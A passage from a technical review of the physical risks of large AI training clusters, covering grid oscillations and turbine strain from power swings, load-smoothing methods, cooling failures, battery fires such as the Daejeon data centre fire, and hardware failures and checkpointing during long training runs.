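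Other simulations suggest that the site matters as much as the size of the load. In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) modelled a 150 MW data centre on a very weak grid. When its load swung by 80 MW in each direction at the grid's natural frequency, the voltage became unstable, even though the grid was well damped against small disturbances. Stronger grids withstood the same swing. In another simulation, two data centres in one area nearly cancelled each other's effect on voltage when their loads swung half a cycle apart, and roughly doubled it when their loads swung together. Using this cancellation in practice would require separate jobs to keep exactly the same rhythm.

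Ko and Zhu placed seven 1 GW data centres in a model of the western American grid and found frequency swings of about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough. Putting the same total load at three larger sites produced stronger oscillations. However, their model grid already had several unstable modes, including one close to 1 Hz, near the centre of the frequency range they assumed for training. Operators could not run a real grid for long in that condition, so the result is better evidence about how siting affects oscillations than about how large the danger is.

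Poor data limits all such studies. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, a 2026 investigation for Bloomberg, describes a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC looked at more than 33 GW of operating American data centres and found that about three quarters of their load models did not adequately represent fast changes in load.

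### Strain on turbine shafts

A turbine and its generator share a long shaft that can twist back and forth at its natural frequencies. If a load's power draw swings at one of these frequencies, the twisting can build up and weaken the metal. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) points out that repeated swings may cause fatigue even when each twist is small.

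It is less clear that training produces enough variation at the right frequencies. Choukse and colleagues describe the 0.2 to 3 Hz band in their trace as close to the natural frequencies of shafts, but elsewhere in the paper they put those natural frequencies at about 7 Hz and above. The basic rhythm of training is too slow to match them, and the harmonics that reach that range are weak. For an ideal square wave that repeats every two seconds with *d* = 0.8, the component at 16 Hz is only about 5 per cent as large as the main one. Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase, which would be a more direct cause.

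The E-STATCOM study simulated a much harsher case, in which the whole data centre swung between 60 and 100 per cent of full power at exactly the shaft's natural frequency of 16 Hz. The E-STATCOM, a grid device with its own energy storage, greatly reduced the shaft's twisting. This result supports using the device as a remedy, but it is little evidence of how often a cluster would behave that way.

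Power swings could also damage a turbine through its blades. Hossain and Chaudhuri (2026) explain in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* that blades can vibrate when the grid runs above or below its normal frequency. Slow swings could therefore shorten a turbine's life even if they don't match a natural frequency of its shaft.

### Ways to smooth the load

Utilities can limit how fast a site's power rises or falls, how far it may vary over short periods, and how much of the variation lies within a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Operators can meet these limits by keeping the chips busy when they would otherwise be idle or by storing energy nearby.

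Microsoft's Firefly program monitors each chip's activity and starts extra matrix multiplications when that activity drops. It has to react within milliseconds and stop as soon as real work resumes. It also uses processor cores for monitoring, and because the extra work runs on the same chip as the training job, a fault in it can crash the job.

Meta rejected this kind of trigger because its power sensors were too slow and because linking the extra work to events in the training software would have required extensive changes to that software. Ardestani and colleagues instead describe a dummy computation that runs all the time and can make a GB200 draw nearly 800 W. It uses only data in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, so it doesn't compete with training for memory. When its own instructions start to take longer than usual, a sign that the training job needs the arithmetic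 units, it yields them. On a cluster that filled a whole Meta region, the method removed the pulses caused by training.

Google's compiler, the software that translates a model into chip instructions before it runs, looks for the points where chips synchronise and spreads the activity around them more evenly.

NVIDIA built power smoothing into the GB200. Operators set a minimum power level, called a floor, and limits on how fast power can rise and fall. When a job stops, the chip holds the floor for a set time and then reduces power gradually. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with a floor at 65 per cent of rated power, using an artificial load that switched on and off. They then simulated a 90 per cent floor on the H100 trace.

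EasyRider, which Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford University, puts a filter and a battery between each rack and its supply. The filter removes very fast changes. The battery smooths slower ones by charging when the rack's power drops and discharging when it rises, without waiting for software. The prototype kept changes in grid power below 10 per cent of the rack's rating per second.

| Method | Evidence | Cost |
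|---|---|---|
| Google's compiler | Measured on realistic training work; swings fell by nearly 50% | Less than 1% of speed; slightly higher average power |
| Firefly | Working software on NVIDIA chips | Less than 5% of speed; processor cores; extra energy |
| Meta's dummy computation | Measured on a region-scale cluster | Less than 3% of speed; extra energy, amount not given |
| GB200 power floor | Real chips at 65%; simulation at 90% | 10.5% more energy in the simulation |
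| EasyRider | 10 kW prototype | About $0.35 per watt of equipment; small battery losses |

Dummy work can use a lot of energy. In the 100,000-chip example, an H100 averages 580 W over a step, and holding it at 700 W throughout would use 21 per cent more energy. The simulated increase of 10.5 per cent is smaller, partly because the floor was below full power. For a job that averages 100 MW, that increase would still add 10.5 MW, or about $9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a site with a fixed supply, the extra power in the gaps may also raise average use close to a breaker's limit.

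NVIDIA's power floor also cannot meet the strictest utilities' limits. The floor can be set no higher than 90 per cent of rated power, and brief peaks may reach 110 per cent, so power can still swing by at least 20 per cent of its rated level. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that lets a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW. They also note that the feature has a limited life, which a counter in the chip tracks. They expect that life to be reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years, but they had no long record of the feature's use in training.

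Batteries avoid most of the wasted energy. They need to handle high power, but only briefly. If a 100 MW cluster suddenly fell to 20 MW, batteries controlled like EasyRider's would absorb 80 MW at first but only about 220 kWh in total. By the same design equations, the 24.9 MW wave in the resonance example would shrink to about 0.7 MW at 0.6 Hz. Equipping 100 MW of racks at the prototype's price would cost $35 million, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost of a site that size.

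Those projections go far beyond what Jensen and colleagues tested. Their prototype handled 10 kW, while a rack of modern AI chips can draw more than 100 kW. In a test on two old graphics chips, the prototype used 19 per cent less energy than dummy work, but much of the saving came from avoiding a warm-up period of about 41 seconds. That period would hardly matter in a training run of several weeks.

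A large battery at the substation protects the grid but not the site's own cables and power supplies. Choukse and colleagues prefer batteries in the racks, with the chips' power floor handling starts, stops and moments when a battery runs out of capacity. As a last resort, they propose a monitor that detects dangerous frequencies and slows the chips, then cuts circuits if slowing fails. Cutting circuits would itself suddenly remove a large load from the grid.

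All these methods also hide some of the rhythm by which an outsider might recognise a training run.

### Reports of worn and broken equipment

Gan and Ranganathan warn that repeated power swings can shorten the life of transformers, generators, cables and backup power systems. The swings can also harm the chips, because power changes cause temperature changes that warp parts and degrade the material that carries heat away. In Google's test, smoothing the load cut the chip's temperature swings from about 20°C to 10°C.

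Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all agreed that the physical strain was evident. The evidence for individual failures is weaker and comes from unnamed people. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that batteries were installed there to reduce the strain. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg. Several people described broken cranks in small gas engines at data centres.

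Andrew Cunningham, who runs GeoPura, said that turbines had cracked at much smaller data centres in the United Kingdom. Drew Baglino of Heron Power said that a site designed for 1 GW might use 1.5 GW for a split second. Both have a commercial interest in the problem, since Cunningham's company supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power and Baglino's is developing equipment to manage the swings. Choukse and colleagues confirm that chips exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, but add that rack power supplies usually keep such peaks from travelling further.

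The turbine reports are plausible because a few on-site generators have to absorb swings that a large grid would spread over hundreds of machines. But the article cites no engineering analysis of the cracks, which could also have come from manufacturing defects or poor maintenance.

The evidence on batteries is somewhat stronger. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres and electricity suppliers, and other people who work with operators said that smoothing batteries sometimes had to be replaced within months or even weeks. Jensen and colleagues' model predicts a life of about 60 years on the H100 trace and about ten years under harsher swings. The equipment may be very different in the two cases. EasyRider's battery uses less than 1 per cent of its capacity in each cycle, whereas a smaller battery would use a much larger share. A swing every 2.5 seconds also adds up to nearly 35,000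 swings a day. Still, the field reports are a reason not to rely on the longer forecast until someone has run such batteries on a full cluster for years.

Smoothing also takes time to design. Chris James, whose company Joulent is developing a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas with Chevron, told Bloomberg that extra engineering had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

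## Heat removal, cooling failures and battery fires

Smoothing a cluster's power draw does not reduce its heat, and dummy work adds more heat. If the cooling water or air stops flowing, chips at full power can overheat within minutes, or within seconds in some designs.

### The flow a rack needs

Engineers size a cooling system with a heat balance:

Q = ṁcΔT

Q is the heat in watts, ṁ is the mass of coolant flowing per second, c is the coolant's specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by 1°C), and ΔT is the coolant's temperature rise between inlet and outlet.

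For the same temperature rise, a litre of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air. Suppose a rack produces 50 kW, about the power budget of Meta's, and the coolant warms by 10°C. Water has a specific heat of 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree, so the rack needs 50,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 1.2 kg of water per second, or 1.2 litres. Air has a specific heat of about 1,005, so the rack would need 5 kg of air per second. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, so this is roughly 4 cubic metres per second.

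### From the chip to the outdoors

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through finned metal blocks on the chips, and cooling units chill the exhaust air before it returns. If 4 cubic metres of air a second flow through a rack 0.6 m wide and 2 m tall, the air moves at about 3.5 metres a second across the rack's whole front. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow. A rack with twice the heat would need twice the airflow to keep the same temperature rise, and so about eight times the fan power. It would also need larger metal blocks on its chips.

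A cold plate is a metal block that sits on the chip and has liquid flowing through fine internal channels. Its main limit is the resistance to heat flow between chip and liquid. If that resistance is 0.03°C per watt (an assumed value), a 1,200 W chip runs 36°C hotter than the coolant beside it. A more powerful chip needs a better plate or colder coolant. The channels also clog easily, so the liquid must stay clean. Cold plates usually cover only the hottest components. If they take 85 per cent of the heat from a 50 kW rack, fans still have to remove 7.5 kW.

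A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through the cold plates and transfers the liquid's heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger, which keeps the two liquids apart. The pump limits how fast the coolant flows, and the exchanger limits how much heat the unit can transfer. One unit often serves several racks, so a fault in it can stop cooling to all of them.

The last stage releases the heat outdoors. A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, cannot make water colder than the outside air. A cooling tower can, because it evaporates some of the water, but it works poorly in humid weather. It also uses a lot of water, about 41 litres a second (3,500 cubic metres a day) to reject 100 MW by evaporation alone. A chiller uses a compressor to pump heat from cold water to warmer surroundings. It still works on hot days, but needs more power and removes less heat.

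Running the coolant warmer lets a site do without chillers for more of the year, but it keeps the chips closer to their temperature limit, which leaves less time to react if cooling fails.

### When the flow stops

When a pump stops, the liquid in the cold plates stops flowing, and both the liquid and the chips warm up. The chips' firmware then lowers their clock speed, and often their voltage, to reduce the heat, which is called thermal throttling. A 28 per cent cut, like the one measured in Amazon's clusters, slows the warming but can't stop it if no heat is leaving. If the temperature keeps rising to a higher, fixed limit, the hardware switches itself off. A synchronous job slows down when the first chips throttle and stops at the first shutdown.

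The heat balance also gives a rough estimate of the time available. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises each second by the power divided by the product of the mass and its specific heat. The masses below are assumptions, and the last column uses the 27°C rise from the Amazon measurement.

| What fails | Heat and what absorbs it | Warming per second | Time to warm by 27°C |
|---|---|---|---|
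| The pump, so coolant stands still | 1.2 kW from one chip into 1 kg of copper and 0.1 kg of water | 1.5°C | 18 seconds |
| Heat removal from one rack's loop, with the pump running | 50 kW into 50 kg of water | 0.24°C | 2 minutes |
| All chillers for a hall, with pumps running and a cold-water tank | 10 MW into 100 tonnes of water | 0.024°C | 19 minutes |

Real equipment has more metal to absorb heat, which lengthens each of these times, as does throttling. In the first case, however, the chip may warm faster than the average suggests, because still water carries heat away poorly. TechRepublic's *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* reports that even a brief loss of cooling can make GPU systems throttle or shut down. This is consistent with the first two rows, but it is a general observation rather than a measured temperature curve.

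The time a rack takes to overheat after cooling stops is inversely proportional to the heat it produces, so a rack at half power has twice as long. A lightly loaded hall can also keep running through a partial cooling failure that would overheat a full one. Suppose a hall has five chillers that together can remove exactly the heat it produces at full load, with no spare, and one fails. The remaining four can remove all the heat at 80 per cent load, but at full load a fifth of the heat is not removed, and the water warms a fifth as fast as it would with no cooling.

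### Power for the chips but not for the cooling

Until the generators start, the servers run on batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). If the pumps have no such backup, the servers keep producing heat with nothing to remove it. In the first row of the table, the chips would overheat before many generators could take over.

Pumps need little backup power. Moving 1.2 litres a second against a pressure of 2 bar, with a pump that is 50 per cent efficient, takes about 480 W, or 1 per cent of the rack's power. A chiller that removes five units of heat for each unit of electricity would need 10 kW for the same rack, adding a fifth to the load on the batteries. A tank of cold water is therefore often a better way to cool the rack until the chiller is running again. Large chillers may also take several minutes to restart, even when the generators work as intended.

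Two well-documented outages show that cooling can fail while the servers still have power.

The first happened on 30 August 2023 at a Sydney data centre in Azure's Australia East region, part of Microsoft's cloud service. The cooling for two data halls consisted of seven chillers, five running and two on standby, according to Microsoft's preliminary review as described in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) lists the main events, in UTC:

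- At 08:41, the voltage on the utility's line dipped briefly.
- At 08:43, five chillers failed to restart.
- At 10:30, monitoring software alerted the storage and database teams to rising failure rates.
- At 11:15, after several restarts, staff had still not stabilised the five chillers.
- At 11:34, Microsoft decided to shut down equipment in both halls.

The first of those alerts came 107 minutes after the chillers failed, far longer than any time in the table. One reason is that the dip tripped only some of the cooling units, according to a Microsoft notice that the software company Elastic posted in *Some hosts in Azure Australia East zone 3 are unreachable* (2023). The halls also held ordinary cloud servers, which usually produce much less heat per rack than AI chips. The alerts recorded failing equipment, so the temperature must have started rising well before 10:30. For these reasons,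 the timeline is a poor guide to how long a dense AI hall would have after losing cooling.

Some components were damaged, and so many storage machines went down that some customers lost access to every copy of their data. Only three staff were on the campus. DCD, a trade publication, reports that the whole outage lasted 46 hours.

The servers' heat made recovery harder after the chillers tripped. In a notice that the accounting software company MYOB passed on to its customers, Microsoft said it had switched off equipment partly to "reduce cooling system load". High computing load is not known to have contributed to the trip.

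In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading for more than ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, although the building never lost power. CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) also reports CME's account that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and several chillers then failed.

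This failure began about 12 hours before the outage, according to a confidential CyrusOne analysis described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because it expected a short interruption based on the information it had. CyrusOne has since installed "additional redundancy to the cooling systems" (Insurance Journal, 2025) and now has more engineers on site in cold weather.

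High computing load played no known part here either. CyrusOne traced the overload to the towers and did not mention extra work on the servers. But both outages would have been harder to manage in a hall full of AI chips, where staff would have less time to try repairs that may not work.

### Hot weather

A heatwave raises the demand for cooling, as Meta's records showed, and makes heat rejection harder at the same time.

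Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, an analysis published in May 2026, found a similar effect in half-hourly grid data for 96 sites in London and the south-east of England. During the heatwaves of July and August 2025, power use rose sharply at the smallest sites, many of which rely on older air conditioning. Such units can draw two or three times their usual power above about 30°C. The article attributes the rise to cooling, not to a change in computing load. The timing suggests this is probably right, but the meters record only a site's total power, so the data cannot confirm it. The data show no cooling failures, and these small sites have little in common with a large liquid-cooled cluster.

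The evidence from the summer of 2026 is more limited. At the end of June, Hale (2026) reported in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that more than half of the world's data centre capacity was at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. This figure measures exposure rather than preparedness. Sites in hot, dry regions may have enough spare cooling and stored water to get through the summer, and some in mild regions may be unprepared for even one unusually hot week.

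Unsteady computing load may also wear out cooling equipment. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists cooling units, batteries and generators as equipment that AI's power swings have damaged. The entry is an AI-generated summary and doesn't identify any particular unit, so it is weak evidence that unsteady load has caused a cooling failure.

### Thermal runaway

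The batteries in a UPS can start a fire. Lithium-ion cells store a lot of energy in a small space and contain a flammable liquid. Damage, overcharging or an external spark can heat a cell until the chemical reactions inside it produce heat too. Thermal runaway begins when the cell generates heat faster than it loses it. The rising temperature then speeds up the reactions, which release more heat. The cell vents flammable gas, often catches fire, and may heat neighbouring cells until they do the same.

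The fire investigators Burgoynes (2023) warn that putting out the flames without stopping thermal runaway can create an explosion hazard, because the cells keep releasing gas that no longer burns off. Firefighters therefore need to cool the batteries, usually with large amounts of water, which data centre staff are reluctant to allow near servers.

A cell's charge level also affects the risk. *Battery tests in Seoul reveal heightened fire risks at full charge* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the city's fire service crushed two common types of small lithium-ion battery in a press, testing five of each type at each charge level. At full charge, four out of five batteries of each type ignited. At 70 per cent, both types released gas, with some thermal runaway or weak flame. At 50 and 30 per cent, none ignited. This matters for data centres because backup batteries need to stay close to fully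 charged. But the tests were few, and the small cells lacked the cabinets and electronic protection of a UPS, so the results don't show how often a backup battery would catch fire.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs the government's computer systems. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out on the fifth floor of its Daejeon data centre while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement to keep them away from the servers. The Korea Times (2025) links the decision to move them to a 2022 battery fire that had taken two of the country's largest internet companies offline.

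Early accounts of what caused the Daejeon data center fire conflicted. An official said the workers had turned off the power, and some witnesses said the sparks came about 40 minutes later. Police found signs of sparking on six of the 384 batteries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire* (2025).

South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection found in September 2026 that the workers had switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected, according to 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Battery cells still hold a voltage after the building's supply is off, so a loose, uninsulated cable can produce a spark. The board only presumes that these two errors started the fire, according to 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*.

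The batteries' age may have contributed. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators* reported that the supplier had advised replacing them in August 2024, more than a year before the fire. The board's explanation, though, is based on how the workers handled the batteries. High computing load is not known to have contributed.

The audit found failures from long before the fire as well as in the response to it. The main contractor had passed the job to another company, which hired two unlicensed firms. An official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. The centre had written an emergency manual for battery fires but kept it on one employee's computer. During the fire, staff did not cut power to the whole room, although the manual required it, and they asked firefighters not to spray the equipment (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting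 to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026).

The fire also knocked out the temperature and humidity controls, so officials shut down systems that had not burned to stop them overheating. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reported that 647 services were offline the next morning. All 709 of the centre's systems eventually stopped, and full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The audit board estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won, about $260 million, including the cost to society.

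Much of the delay came from how the centre stored its backups. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the original system, and for some systems the fire destroyed both copies. If all of a training run's checkpoints are stored in the same hall as its chips, one fire could likewise destroy both.

### Have fires and power failures doubled?

The trade press report *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, from DCD, relies on the Energy Incident Register, an online database that collects public reports. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* gives the yearly counts as 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to the time of the report. The register then held 93 incidents from 26 countries since 2010, and 52 of them involved fire or heat. UPS and battery rooms accounted for 22, more than any other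 location, but in 53 cases the public reports did not identify the equipment.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise from 8 to 20. If the true rate had been the same in both years, the probability of at least 20 of the 28 incidents falling in 2025 would have been below 2 per cent. The larger problem is that the register can include only incidents that someone has made public, and journalists now pay far more attention to data centres than they did a few years ago. The number of sites has also grown, so the count could rise without any increase in the risk at each site.

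Later additions to the register illustrate the problem. ServerNews reports that the register soon grew from 93 incidents to 174, but the number since 2024 rose only from 47 to 50. The other 78 additions were older cases that the first count had missed, so the share of incidents since 2024 fell from about half to 29 per cent. If the three newer additions all belonged to 2024, that year's total would be 11, and the 20 in 2025 would be less than double that.

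First reports can also be wrong about the cause. In May 2025, early reports blamed batteries for a fire at a data centre in Hillsboro, Oregon. Investigators later traced it to an electrical cabinet connected to the UPS, according to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026). The register publishes provisional entries from early reports and rechecks them as more sources appear, as its entry *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026) shows.

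Two of the fires in 2026 also began in or near backup power equipment. In June, one started in a lithium-ion battery room in New Delhi (Uptime Institute, 2026). In September, another probably started in transformers in the UPS room of a Seoul data centre, according to ServerNews' *В Южной Корее опять загорелся ЦОД и опять из-за систем электропитания*. High computing load is not known to have contributed to these two fires or to the one at Hillsboro.

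The Uptime Institute's surveys of operators suggest that individual sites are becoming more reliable. On-site outages fell for the fifth year in a row, according to Data Centre & Network News' *External threats a rising cause of outages for data centres*. Power remained the leading cause, though its share of the most serious outages fell from 54 per cent in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Uptime Institute*. Uptime Institute (2022) found that fires were not becoming more frequent relative to the number of data centres or their computing load, but that review predates most of the AI building boom. The surveys also cover outages of every kind, so a rise in rare events such as fires could go unnoticed.

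The number of fires can therefore rise while outages per site fall, because there are many more sites. The institute's 2026 report lists high-density computing as a newer contributor to outages, but the register's figures cannot show whether heavily loaded clusters catch fire more often. Showing that would require the number of fires per megawatt in use and the load at the time of each fire.

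## Hardware failures and silent errors during long training runs

A training run may finish without a fire or cooling failure, but individual chips, memory, cables and drives fail routinely, and these failures stop the largest synchronous jobs many times a day. Other faults let the job continue but slow every chip, or put wrong numbers into the model without triggering an alarm.

### Why bigger jobs fail more often

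If each server fails on average once every D days, independently of the others, a synchronous job on n servers stops about every D ÷ n days, because any one failure stops the whole job.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or about one per server every 435 days. If each server held eight GPUs, as in Lablup's cluster and most machines of this class, the job used about 4,000 servers and was interrupted about nine times a day, or every 2.6 hours.

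Meta's earlier Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The later job had twice as many chips, but its failure rate per server was about 40 per cent lower.

Meta attributes 78 per cent of the later job's interruptions to hardware. The leading cause was high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory beside each GPU's processor, with 155 of 678 interruptions. Devices on the PCIe bus, which links components inside a server, caused another 122. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, previously the leading cause, accounted for only 50 after Meta fixed specific faults and aggressively removed malfunctioning chips. The 78 per cent appears to include operating-system faults, reboots and unknown causes, while the clearly physical categories add up to about 65 per cent.

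At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, would stop about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. It would have a 30 per cent chance of running for an hour without an interruption.

Most published estimates of the time between failures are shorter. Lablup cites an estimate of about 30 minutes, and Llama 3's failure rate would give the same figure. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of less than half an hour from network link failures alone. That estimate assumes each link lasts five years on average, and five years divided by 100,000 links is 26 minutes.

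Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs is 18 minutes between failures, which implies nearly three times the failure rate of its 32,000-GPU job. Salpekar and colleagues call the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so the reason for the higher rate is unclear. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a projection from Meta's clusters of 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs, which also scales to 18 minutes at 100,000. The two figures may come from the same older data.

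Scaling by the number of servers also assumes that all servers are equally reliable. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Finding a few bad servers can therefore greatly improve a cluster's reliability.

New types of chip tend to fail more often at first. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) reports a median of 2.67 hours between failures for jobs on more than 1,440 newly introduced accelerators. Llama 3's training run went about as long between failures with eleven times as many chips. Microsoft then began testing nodes before each job and automated much of the repair process, and within months a job on 2,048 chips ran for more than 79 hours without interruption. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of AMD's MI350X chips at Meta has also fallen, to less than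 half its peak.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints cost time, but infrequent ones mean more lost work after each failure. Suppose the chips stop for C minutes to save a checkpoint, and do so every τ minutes. Saving then takes up a fraction C/τ of the time. A failure every M minutes destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further τ/(2M). The total is

overhead ≈ C/τ + τ/(2M)

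This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

τ ≈ √(2CM)

If saving takes one minute and failures come every 50 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 50) = 10 minutes. Saving then takes 10 per cent of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 10 per cent. If each restart also takes 10 minutes, the job loses a further 20 per cent and does useful work only about 60 per cent of the time.

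If each save stopped the chips for only six seconds, the best interval between saves would be about three minutes, and the overhead, excluding restarts, would fall from 20 to 6 per cent.

Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on effective training. With an interruption every 2.6 hours, a 5 per cent loss is about eight minutes per interruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* estimates checkpoint overhead alone at 12 to 43 per cent at large scale, which is too high for at least this well-run cluster.

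At larger scale, restarting becomes the bigger problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that Meta's customised version of NVIDIA's communication library took 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000. Finding a replacement server could take up to five minutes, although keeping spares ready made this much faster. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Loading the saved state is often a small part of the delay. In the coordinated restart described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), loading took 11.8 per cent of the time between the failure and the first completed step.

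Some failures can be fixed without replacing hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent.

### Keeping the other chips running

Fault-tolerant training confines a failure to part of the cluster. In Meta's test, Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, recovery works as follows:

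1. The healthy groups wait 60 seconds for the failed group, then drop it and repeat the interrupted step.
2. They continue training while the failed group replaces the faulty server and restarts.
3. The recovering group copies the latest state of the model directly from GPUs in the healthy groups.
4. In its first step back, it contributes a gradient of zero. The normal exchange then gives it the same update as the others, and it resumes training in the next step.

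Meta says that this reduces the complete stall after each failure from 10 minutes to three. For the other seven minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 groups keep working. With a failure every 18 minutes, the effective training time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80 per cent

compared with 8 ÷ 18 = 44 per cent for synchronous recovery. (The paper prints 11/18 in this formula, but only 11/12 gives its result.)

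The three-minute figure includes fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the experiment, training stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. A software bug caused 45 seconds of the first stall. Another 45 came from Meta's power-smoothing software, which reacted when all 98,000 GPUs stopped at once. The benefit also depends heavily on how often failures occur:

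| Recovery method | Failure every 50 minutes | Failure every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 10-minute stall | 80% | 44% |
| Fault-tolerant, 4.7-minute stall as measured | 90% | 72% |
| Fault-tolerant, 3-minute stall as projected | 93% | 80% |

These percentages leave out checkpoint saves and repeated work. Including them would widen the gap, because synchronous recovery sends every chip back to the last checkpoint, while healthy groups in the fault-tolerant system repeat at most one step.

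Losing a group means some training steps use less data, which could affect the finished model. Meta could run only one brief full-scale test, so it studied this effect on 256 GPUs with models that use three billion parameters per token. Even when three groups failed at once, the training loss (the model's prediction error) and scores on coding, reasoning, maths and general text eventually matched those of uninterrupted training. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that results from such small models may not carry over to full scale.

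Other systems also let training continue on fewer machines, but few studies compare them. *FailBench* (2026) tests eight fault-tolerance methods on seven types of distributed training under the same schedule of failures, and says that no published study had done this.

### Slow chips and jobs that hang

A degraded chip or network link, known as a straggler, can delay a job for hours without stopping it. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59 per cent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had stragglers and finished about 35 per cent late on average. It also cites a study in which stragglers affected 42.5 per cent of jobs and wasted 10.4 per cent of all GPU hours. The main causes in that study were uneven division of the work and pauses in the software, so a slow chip is not necessarily faulty.

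Hardware faults that slow training can be hard to detect. Liu and colleagues point out that standard health checks often miss slow nodes because they mainly test whether a node gives correct results. Ferrero and colleagues list thermal throttling, network adapter errors and deteriorating optical links as causes of slowdowns. They cite an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns due to network congestion, and hardware faults can last much longer. Their software measures each network path during training and reroutes traffic around slow ones. It made some simulated jobs up to five times as fast, but the working prototype had only eight GPUs.

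Some faults stop all progress but produce no error message. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance job in which one GPU became defective and every other GPU froze almost at once, waiting for data. The job hung for 10 minutes until a timeout ended it. Engineers had no record of which machine was at fault and reproduced the problem only after running a small training job for more than six hours.

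Better tracing can find the source of a failure much faster. Meta's software records which GPUs are waiting for which others, then traces the delay back to the GPU that caused it. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Those tests used hundreds of GPUs per job, although Meta also runs the tool on jobs with 32,000 or more.

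### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that gives a wrong result without triggering an alert. Error-correcting codes catch most errors in memory, and similar checks protect network links, but many arithmetic circuits have no such protection. A defective circuit can return a valid but wrong number. When the chips exchange gradients, the error can spread to every copy of the model.

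The best recent measurement of silent errors comes from Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They built AEGIS, a detector that checks calculations during training at ByteDance. For a matrix product C = AB, one check tests whether the row sums of C equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, which takes far less work than calculating the full product. Another check compares results that training already computes twice. AEGIS repeats suspicious multiplications during idle moments to confirm errors. The system slowed training by 0.86 per cent.

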